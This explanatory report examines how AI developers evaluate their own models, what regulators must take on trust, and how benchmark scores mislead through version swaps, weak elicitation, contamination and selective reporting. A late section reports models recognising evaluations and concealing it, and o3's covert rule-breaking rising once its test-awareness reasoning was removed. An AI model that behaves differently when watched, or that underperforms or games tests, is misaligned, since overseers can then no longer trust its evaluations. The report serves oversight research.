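# Self-regulated evaluation of AI models: how it works, what it takes on trust and how it fails

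## How self-regulated evaluation works and what it asks others to trust

In self-regulated evaluation, a company that develops an AI model (the developer) tests the model itself and reports the results to an outside body that relies on them (the institution). The developer decides which tests to run and what to report, within whatever rules apply. The institution may be a regulator, a government institute for AI safety, a standards organisation or the operator of a public ranking of models. It receives a document, and usually cannot see how many tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, or what else the developer did with the test questions.

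### A test, a score and a threshold

A model evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure something about a model, most often how well it does a certain kind of work. Suppose a developer worries that its new language model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer finds a test of 500 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to them, sets a threshold of 60 per cent, and a model that reaches it may go on sale only with extra safeguards. The model gets 290 questions right, or 58 per cent, so the developer releases it with the ordinary safeguards and reports a score below the threshold.

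*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft Research India on testing models with secret questions, gives a notation for this arithmetic that will be useful later. M is the design of the model and w its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model answers. The test has t questions x₁ … xₜ with correct answers l₁ … lₜ. For each question, zᵢ is 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ and 0 if not, and the accuracy is (z₁ + … + zₜ) / t, here 290/500. A score therefore belongs to one particular w. If the developer trains the model further, w changes, and the old score applies to a model that is no longer in use.

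Chance also affects the score. If the 500 questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, the standard error of a 58 per cent score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 500), about 2.2 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 54 to 62 per cent. The threshold lies inside that interval, so even in this simple case someone at the company had to decide how to interpret a close result.

### From the test to the report

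Self-regulated evaluation involves a developer, a model, a test and, only at the end, an institution. The developer first writes a test, buys one or downloads a benchmark, which is a test that many people use on many models so that they can compare scores. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of ten members formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what ability they want to measure before they look for a suitable test.

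Next the developer picks a version of the model, usually from more than one. Training takes months and produces intermediate copies. The developer may also make one version of the finished model that refuses dangerous requests and keep a "helpful-only" version that does not.

To run a test, evaluators have to word the instructions, decide whether the model gets tools or several attempts, and set how long it may reason before it answers. These choices are part of elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. NAAIMES treats elicitation as a series of experiments, in which evaluators change a setting, look at the effect and change it again. They should do this on different questions from the ones they will finally score. The network counts using the same questions for both among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

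Multiple-choice answers are trivial to score. For essays or code, a second AI model often does the marking against a written scheme, and evaluators then have to check a sample of its marks against human judgement. After that, the developer draws its conclusion and writes the report. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announces draft guidance that groups the same work into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and addresses both developers and outside evaluators.

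Nothing in the report ties it to the steps before it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on AI are technically feasible once a model is in use, covers three vendors of evaluation tools, including Amazon's cloud service. None of the three adds a cryptographic signature that would expose later tampering with its results. Outsiders who rely on the score have to trust that the report is honest and complete.

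### Who holds the model and who holds the test

Evaluators commonly sort evaluations by who conducts them. The developer conducts first-party evaluations, and a body independent of the developer conducts third-party evaluations. The meaning of "second-party" varies. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, second-party evaluators are contractors of the developer. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for another team in the same company, a related organisation or a customer. The labels can also overstate an evaluation's independence. Studies of early audits, summarised in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), found many "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

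Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, hold that being a separate organisation is not enough to make an evaluator independent. They define independent evaluators as those who exercise their own judgement on methods and findings, publish without undue influence, and have the means to run and repeat tests and to keep going over time. Those means mattered in the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, where evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers, money and model access behind them were never more than partially independent.

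Rajore and colleagues distinguish five set-ups by where the model and the test physically are while the test runs. The last row of the table adds self-regulated evaluation for comparison.

| Set-up | Who holds the model | Who holds the test | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model owner | The developer, who answers queries over the internet | The test's owner, but the developer receives every question | That the developer does not train on the questions |
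| Trusted dataset owner | Anyone, because the developer has published the weights | The test's owner, who also runs the test | That the test's owner runs it correctly |
| Trusted third party | A neutral host | The same neutral host | That the host keeps both secret and runs the test properly |
| Secure enclave | The developer, who sends an encrypted copy | The test's owner, who sends an encrypted copy | The hardware |
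| Cryptographic computation | The developer throughout | The test's owner throughout | The cryptography and, in the fastest systems, that both sides follow the protocol |
| Self-regulated evaluation | The developer | The developer | The developer, on every point |

A secure enclave is hardware that decrypts the model and the test in a sealed environment, runs the evaluation and releases only the result. Even the machine's operator cannot see inside. Rajore and colleagues measured little loss of speed. In the cryptographic set-up, no machine ever holds both the model and the test. The two parties exchange messages that look random, and at the end each learns only the score, although both must know the model's design beforehand.

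In July 2026, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* set out a programme in which the agency acts as a neutral host. Owners of unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects the submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information. The programme started with three tests and the results of a single model.

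All five set-ups in the classification assume that somebody other than the developer owns the test. Even with a trusted model owner, the test's owner sends the questions, sees the answers and works out the score. In self-regulated evaluation there is usually no separate test owner, so the developer does all of this itself.

### The mutual privacy problem

One reason why outsiders do not simply take over is that neither side can safely show the other what it holds. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this difficulty a short formal statement. Let M be the owner of a model and E an outside evaluator. I_M is everything M knows and I_E everything E knows. P_M is the part of I_M that M wants to keep from E, and P_E the part of I_E that E wants to keep from M. R_E is what E needs from M in order to do the evaluation,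 and R_M is what M needs from E. There is a privacy problem if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅,

that is, if the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅ also holds.

P_M may contain the model's weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, along with its design, its training data and the details of its safeguards. A thorough evaluator would like to see much of this, and would also like a version of the model without safeguards. P_E contains the test questions, which lose their value once a model has trained on them, and often the scoring method. R_M includes assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds. The owner doesn't need the questions themselves, but the obvious way to get this assurance is to watch what the evaluator types, which reveals them. Evaluators usually send queries over the developer's own interface, and Bucknall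 and colleagues see no way for evaluators to confirm in that arrangement that the developer keeps no log.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators could get much of the benefit of openness from better access and information, without telling the developer what they are about to test. They accept that a developer who understands an evaluation can help with it. Anthropic's staff made this point after an outside group, now called METR, had examined one of the company's models. When they saw the final report, they realised they could have helped the evaluators find more.

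Self-regulated evaluation removes the conflict by leaving out the evaluator. The developer owns both the model and the test, so it has nothing to hide from itself. But the institution now needs the information, because it cannot judge a report without knowing a good part of what is in P_M. The mutual problem becomes one-sided and, at least in principle, easier to solve, because only the developer's secrets need protection.

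### Why institutions accept the arrangement

There are good reasons to let developers test their own models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argues that nothing can replace internal evaluation, because a developer's researchers know how the model was made and have deeper access to it than any interface allows. They can test unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and they can test throughout training, when a bad result could still lead them to change the model. Internal testing also keeps the weights within the company.

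Outside evaluators work under worse conditions. They typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Wider access also has drawbacks, since a third party might leak secrets, though the paper describes this as unlikely, and the developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators. Few governments are ready to step in. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, and the European AI Office is the only evaluation body among them with power to act on what it finds.

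After a public consultation, the US telecommunications agency NTIA accepted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. It also recorded an industry argument that firms required to publish their self-assessments will examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. NTIA still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, because firms may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would and because independent checks have proved necessary in other fields.

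The case against self-regulated evaluation rests mostly on incentives. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer deciding whether its own product is too risky to release is also trying to be fast and first to market, and that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

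These arguments conflict less than they appear to. Access, speed and the security of the weights are reasons for the developer to run the tests, but not for it to be the only one who knows which tests it ran. Only the argument about candour supports keeping that information private, and it applies only to publication. An institution could read an account of the tests in confidence, though a company's staff might be as guarded with a regulator as with newspapers.

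### What the institution takes on trust

An institution that accepts the developer's result of 58 per cent for its model also accepts at least five other things.

Self-regulated evaluation asks others to trust that the model tested is the model in use. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer could use one version for evaluation and sell another, so that each does well in its own setting, and compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had to write software that detected when a car was being tested, because the cars were in other people's hands. An AI developer would not need such software, because it generally knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the model. The two versions can differ without any intent to deceive. NAAIMES warns that providers sometimes serve a degraded model because they have compressed its weights or misconfigured it. Models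 also keep changing after release, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues.

In self-regulated evaluation, others must trust that the developer tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is good news for the company, and careless instructions produce low scores. Safeguards also lower scores, because a model that declines to answer 100 questions about viruses loses up to 100 marks even though it may know the answers.

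Self-regulated evaluation requires others to trust that the developer did not train the model on the test. Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. On a benchmark that customers look at, contamination makes the model look more capable than it is. On a test of dangerous abilities, it would normally raise the score and so work against the company, unless the company used the questions to train the model to fail or refuse them.

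The institution also trusts that the developer has reported every run. Suppose the developer tried three sets of instructions and the model scored 58, 61 and 63 per cent. A report that gives only the 58 contains no false statement, but it is selective, and the reader has no way of noticing. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

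Finally, the institution trusts that the conclusion follows from the results. The developer may have set the 60 per cent threshold before or after the test, and it may have ignored the margin of error. It has also concluded from a score of 58 per cent on multiple-choice questions that the model does not need extra safeguards, which requires an argument beyond the score itself.

### The use record

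A use record lists every test a developer ran, with the model version, date, settings and number of runs, and everything else the developer used the test material for. For the virology test, it would list every time anyone put the questions to any version of the model, including trial runs and abandoned attempts, and every other use of the questions, especially in training.

An earlier form of this idea appears in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), in which Brundage, Avin and colleagues called for developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims that others can bring evidence for or against. Among other measures, they recommended that standards bodies, universities and industry develop requirements for audit trails, which are running records of how people built and deployed an AI system, in safety-critical applications. The closest official model today is the list of records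 that NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep: full logs of what the model received and produced, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. NAAIMES also wants evaluators to label each run as debugging or final and to note which settings they tried and discarded. This is close to a use record, but the advice is for third-party evaluators, who are not the people with the conflict of interest, and it covers only their tests, not other uses of the test material.

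A record that a developer compiles about itself must also be trusted. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish evidence that a company discloses, which an auditor has to assume is correct, from evidence that the auditor gathers by experiment with granted access. A use record starts out as disclosed evidence. To be worth much, it must be complete, meaning that it contains every run, so that the absence of an entry shows that no run took place. Secure hardware that signs each run might help ensure this, as might an outsider who can compare the record with the developer's own systems.

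It seems plausible that an institution could check most of the five assumptions with such a record and hardly any without it. The institution could compare the version tested with the version on sale. Bucknall and colleagues note that an arbitrary serial number would be enough for this, so the developer would not need to reveal anything about the model's design. The institution could also count the runs and check whether the questions were ever used in training. It could see how many kinds of instructions the developer tried and how much reasoning the developer allowed the model, but it would still have to judge whether that was enough. For the conclusion, dates would show whether the threshold was set before the score was obtained, but the rest would remain open to argument.

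Without the record, an institution can run the questions on the released model and see whether it gets a similar score. This is useful, but it tests only the public version, with its safeguards, and gives no information about earlier runs. The institution can also look for signs of contamination from outside, but Rajore and colleagues reviewed the available methods and judged none of them foolproof. The claim would still be wrong, or at least much too strong, if institutions could infer bad results from a developer's silence. It would also be wrong if most serious failures came from sources that no record covers.

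Suppose the record for the virology test is complete and in order. The institution then knows that this model, after the recorded amount of effort, got 58 per cent on these 500 questions. Whether that score means an amateur could get no useful help from the model is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users take it to measure. Individual questions are fairly easy to check, even on a secret test. Rajore and colleagues show that if an auditor examines 100 questions at random and finds them all good, then at least 95 per cent of the whole test is good, except with a probability of about 0.006. But 500 good questions about laboratory faults may have little to do with whether a novice using the model's advice succeeds at a bench. The model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and NAAIMES cautions that a model may have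 picked up the cue even if it never mentions being tested.

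## Which model is tested and how hard the developer tries

The 58 per cent score in the virology example depends on which version of the model the developer chose to test and how hard it tried to bring out what that version could do. Either choice can shift a score by more than the two points that kept the model under the threshold.

### A score belongs to one version and its settings

A model's accuracy A depends on its weights w and its settings s. The settings are the developer's elicitation choices, such as how much computing the model may use to answer, and any filters around the model. The developer measures A(w, s), but the institution wants to know A(w′, s′), where w′ and s′ are the weights and settings that customers use, or that a determined criminal could arrange. The reported score is good evidence about the public model only if these differences have little effect on accuracy,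 and somebody has to show that this is the case.

Developers have sound reasons to test a version other than the one they sell. Testing an early copy leaves time for changes, though the finished model may have learned more since. A version that never refuses better shows what the model knows, while the finished product better shows what an ordinary customer can get out of it. Some tests use a version between these two. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within NIST, compared three American models with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are protections that work around the model, such as classifiers, but left on the model-level safeguards, which are part of the model itself.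 Scores from that arrangement may be higher than the public could obtain and still lower than the models' best possible scores.

The same model can also exist in several forms, because companies round the weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the rounded form that Z.ai seems to serve to users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the rounding had not significantly hurt performance.

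Reports of results on long tasks should state the computing budget. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the report had left out the limit, readers could not tell how much the result depended on the model and how much on the budget.

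Some developers do publish their settings. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a sheet for Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives the exact model identifier, the number of runs behind several averages and, for one test, the maximum number of steps. It also discloses that rivals' scores come variously from the rivals' own reports, public leaderboards and Google's own runs, so the comparison mixes results that different people obtained under different settings.

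### The Deep Think dispute

Developers do not repeat every test after every update. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a safety buffer that Google relies on between tests. Each dangerous ability has a critical level and a lower alert threshold. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. This assumption holds as long as no update in between adds more capability than the gap between the threshold and the critical level. Google also tests when it detects a significant jump in capability, and Google decides what counts as significant.

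On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google published no safety results with the update. As Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google had promised in its safety framework to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks how AI companies keep their safety promises. When the group asked about new tests, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. In answer to a follow-up question, Google said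 it had also run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Google's first answer had a respectable argument behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who thought the critics were missing the point. Brown argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computing it uses to answer, and that anyone willing to build the surrounding software could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. Companies should therefore test what a model can do when someone spends, say, $1,000 on a question. If they had, the release of Deep Think would probably have changed little. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could already build equivalent software, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with it from the start, and if they could not, Deep Think needed its own tests.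 He added that making heavy computing easy to use itself helps malicious users.

Brown's argument is about settings, but the model's weights had also changed. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it describes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 without the Deep Think mode. If these scores are comparable, the new model accounts for about 46 of the 53.5 points between the new Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and the mode for only 7.5.

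The later test results mostly supported Google's judgement that the model was safe to launch. The card for 3.1 Pro reports a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think. The model stayed under the critical level in every area, although it passed the alert threshold in cyberattack skills, as its predecessor had. Once Google DeepMind took computing costs into account, Deep Think did considerably worse in that area than the ordinary mode. But for a week the only published tests were of a model with different weights, and users had no way to know this. An identifier for the version in use would have shown the difference on the first day. A later section describes how cryptography could make such an identifier hard to fake.

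Google had been more careful before. It gave the previous generation's Deep Think its own model card, and in late 2025 it held back the first Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Google revised its framework in April 2026, and according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the revision makes it easier to understand when and how the company reassesses new model versions.

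### Llama 4 on a public ranking

Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score earned by a version it did not release. The score came from LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, which Simon Willison reproduced, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, enough for second place. The Maverick that people could download ranked 32nd once LMArena had tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

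LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to please human voters, and announced changes to its policies. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena corrected for style, the entry fell from second place to fifth.

Meta had some defence. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". Meta said it was trying out all sorts of versions. The ordinary version's 32nd place doesn't prove that Maverick was a poor model, since the differences in score were often marginal and some old models ranked above widely used newer ones. Meta's announcement was accurate for readers who noticed the word "experimental". LMArena could test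 the ordinary version because Meta had published its weights. With a closed model, it would have had to test whatever the company's own interface supplied.

### Why weak effort raises no alarm

Meta's customisation raised a score on a capability benchmark, where developers want high scores. If clumsy instructions hold a model back on such a benchmark, the developer's staff will look for the cause and fix it. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score suits the company, so nobody has a commercial reason to ask why the model scored low. Poor handling by the testers can produce the same score as a real lack of ability.

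This pressure exists even in companies that take the tests seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, wrote that its old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

Even a small lapse in effort can matter. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 its mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. If plain instructions had lowered the virology model's score by 5 per cent, better ones would have raised it from 58 to about 61, which is over the threshold. Marking rules can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, at first did not accept multiple-choice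 answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that after the company changed this rule, Llama 4 Scout, the smaller counterpart to Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 points on its index with no change to the model.

Outsiders could detect weak effort by getting a higher score themselves, but they seldom work under conditions that allow it. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, guardrails on a released model can hide its full abilities, and rate limits may leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. Testers who get access before release have little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These conditions make false negatives more likely, meaning that evaluators miss an ability the model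 has. An outsider's false negative then appears to confirm the developer's low score.

An institution could get a rough idea of how hard a developer tried on its tests for dangerous capabilities by comparing them with its tests of general ability. Suppose a company reports its mathematics scores with maximum reasoning, averaged over five runs, and its virology score with default reasoning and a single run. The institution could ask why the company tried harder at mathematics, even without knowing how high the virology score could have gone.

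### Scores before and after safeguards

Refusals explain part of the gap between a model's score and its ceiling, and a report that counted them would help readers estimate that part. Suppose the virology model refused 40 of the 500 questions and got 290 of the other 460 right, which is 63 per cent. If it would do as well on the 40 it refused, a version that never refuses would also score about 63 per cent and cross the threshold.

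Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, propose that companies report dangerous-capability results from both before and after they add safeguards. The results before safeguards show what an attacker could gain by tricking the model, retraining it or stealing an unprotected copy. The results after safeguards show whether the protections work, and testers should attack them to find out. If a model is harmless only because it knows little, its results give no assurance about its safeguards, which may fail on a more capable successor. A model that refuses well may still know a great deal, so its safety would depend on those refusals.

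Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found that OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic gave results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not clearly define the term or give results for the models with safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Meta published one sentence about Llama 3.1, saying it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users. Alibaba published basic results for Qwen-2.5 with safeguards, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1. These reports are now old, but they show how differently companies acted when each could choose for itself.

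Bowen and colleagues also ran a small test of four models to show what the pair of results adds. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to pass the filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A report that gave only the knowledge scores would have made the two models look equally risky. The figures illustrate the method rather than rate the models, because the knowledge test is a stand-in for testing versions without safeguards and Bowen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary.

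For open-weight models, test results without safeguards matter most, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks in building software exploits, even with its safeguards in place. Z.ai, the model's developer, had published no results on safeguards.

### What happens when outsiders rerun the tests

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's concerns OpenAI's o3 model and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems, when most rival models managed about 2 per cent. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10 per cent (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

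The gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's had several innocent explanations. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and said it had tuned the released one for speed. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power per answer or different questions, since the December test had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's.

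The different questions cannot account for the whole gap if the 180 problems were all among the later 290. If the released model had solved a quarter of the 180, which is 45, and none of the additional problems, it would have scored 15.5 per cent, more than it actually did. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the model version, software or computing power, or from chance. OpenAI may have been honest about all of this, but anyone who chose o3 because of the December headline got a different model from the one tested.

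CAISI (2026) made a more controlled comparison using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference, because CAISI got the same score as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The large gaps were on tests that DeepSeek's report did not include.

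| Test | In DeepSeek's report | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not choose tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. Some of the gap may still come from CAISI's methods. It ran the agent tasks with generic software and a fixed token budget, and a model may do better with tools that suit it. CAISI accepts that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its instructions, software and budgets. But CAISI tested the American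 models under the same conditions. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or the model may be weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

The GLM-5.2 comparison in July 2026 had a similar result. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, CAISI measured 41.7 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 60.7 per cent for Opus 4.8, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. The two models were level on GPQA-Diamond.

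In both cases, CAISI corrected an overstated claim about ability using only the model's weights and a test the developer had never seen. It needed no record of what the developer had done, which counts against the idea that the main weakness is always that outsiders cannot see how developers use evaluations. This is weaker evidence about safety testing, where the developer's likely error is a score that is too low, and an outsider can expose that error only by getting more out of the model than the developer did. Z.ai had reported no results on cyberattack skills, so CAISI had no developer result to compare with its finding that GLM-5.2 was about as capable there as Claude Opus 4.6.

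### Models that recognise a test

Even a developer that tries hard on the right version may get a misleading result, because some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, according to O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic examined the internal workings of another of its models, Mythos Preview, and found unspoken signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent in the model's written reasoning, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When Apollo Research and OpenAI deleted o3's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. An institution that sees only the developer's report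 cannot detect any of this from a reassuring score, even if the developer has honestly recorded every run and setting. Testing the public model would not reveal it either, since the experiments required access to the model's reasoning or internal workings. The institution can ask the developer how often the model recognised tests, whether or not it said so, and how it scored after the developer had suppressed that recognition. The answers may still be inconclusive. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concluded from Google's 217-page safety report on that model, from October 2026, that it recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did and that the effect on the results is unclear.

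## What a developer can do with the test questions

A developer that tests its own model needs a copy of the questions. In the virology example, the 500 questions arrive as a file, usually with the answers. An outsider who tests a model on the developer's servers also gives the developer the questions, one query at a time. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that this makes an AI test harder to keep secret than a school exam. A student remembers only a little of an exam, whereas a company can log every test question.

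A 2024 survey by Balloccu and colleagues, summarised by Rajore and colleagues, found that 42 per cent of the papers it reviewed might have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers had used the models under terms that did not rule out training on conversations. The survey put the total at about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on this data, but the figures do not show that it did.

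### From copying the questions to fixing the model

Training on the questions and their answers is the misuse that outsiders are most likely to notice, because a model can sometimes recite what it has trained on. A developer that does this on purpose and presents the score as a measure of ability commits misconduct. Developers can also train on test questions by accident, because training data comes largely from the web, where copies of published tests are easy to find. Rajore and colleagues note that companies have trouble recognising test items and filtering them out. Some questions were online before they were used in a test. The exam-style benchmark MMLU drew on practice papers for graduate admission and medical licensing in the United States, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of privately run tests.

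Close copies are harder to trace. If a developer rewords the virology questions, changes the numbers or translates them, a search of the training data for the original wording will miss them. Here too, a developer can train on the copies without meaning to cheat. Some multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, and Rajore and colleagues warn that a model that has seen the English version may carry the answers over into other languages.

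The developer might instead write 10,000 new questions about the same laboratory faults and train the model on those. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this targeted practice "benchmaxxing" and use "benchleaking" only when the test's own questions enter the training data. Much of it is ordinary engineering, since a company whose customers want help in laboratories should have its model practise on laboratory problems. It becomes misleading when the model improves only on the test's topics and format but the developer presents the score as a measure of something broader.

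Tuning the instructions leaves no trace in the model's weights at all. A team that tries forty sets of instructions on the 500 questions and keeps the best has fitted the instructions to those questions, which is why NAAIMES wants evaluators to tune on different ones. The team may also use the scores to choose between training methods, so the test shapes the model even though no question ever enters the training data. (Repeated use of one test to pick a winner has its own statistics, which a later section covers.)

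Patching known failures is the hardest use of the test questions to object to, since safety tests are meant to find failures. Suppose a company sends its model 500 dangerous requests and the model complies with 50 of them, or 10 per cent. Engineers train it to refuse those 50, run the test again and get zero. If the model learned little beyond those 50, it may still comply with nearly 10 per cent of the dangerous requests that are not in the test. If it learned a general lesson, that rate has fallen too. The second score is zero in both cases, and reporting it is not improper unless the company hides that it first trained the model on the requests it had failed.

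### Why a high score on a known test proves little by itself

In *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) argue that missing information was not the main problem in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, because regulators had the cars and could have driven them under any conditions. But any practical test covers a finite number of conditions, and the engineers knew which ones. According to some reports, Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, and the German test lasted 20.

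Their lemma puts this in general form. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, Y the set of possible answers and T the rule that gives the correct answer to each input. Let S, the test, be a finite subset of X, and let μ be a probability distribution that describes how often each input occurs in real use. If X is infinite and Y has more than one member, then for every S and μ there is a model M such that

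M(x) = T(x) for every x in S, and μ({x : M(x) ≠ T(x)}) = 1 − μ(S).

To prove it, let M answer every question in S correctly and every other question incorrectly. A wrong answer always exists because Y has at least two members. If the 500 virology questions are a tiny fraction of what people will ask the model, μ(S) is close to zero, and M gets full marks on the test while being wrong nearly all the time in use.

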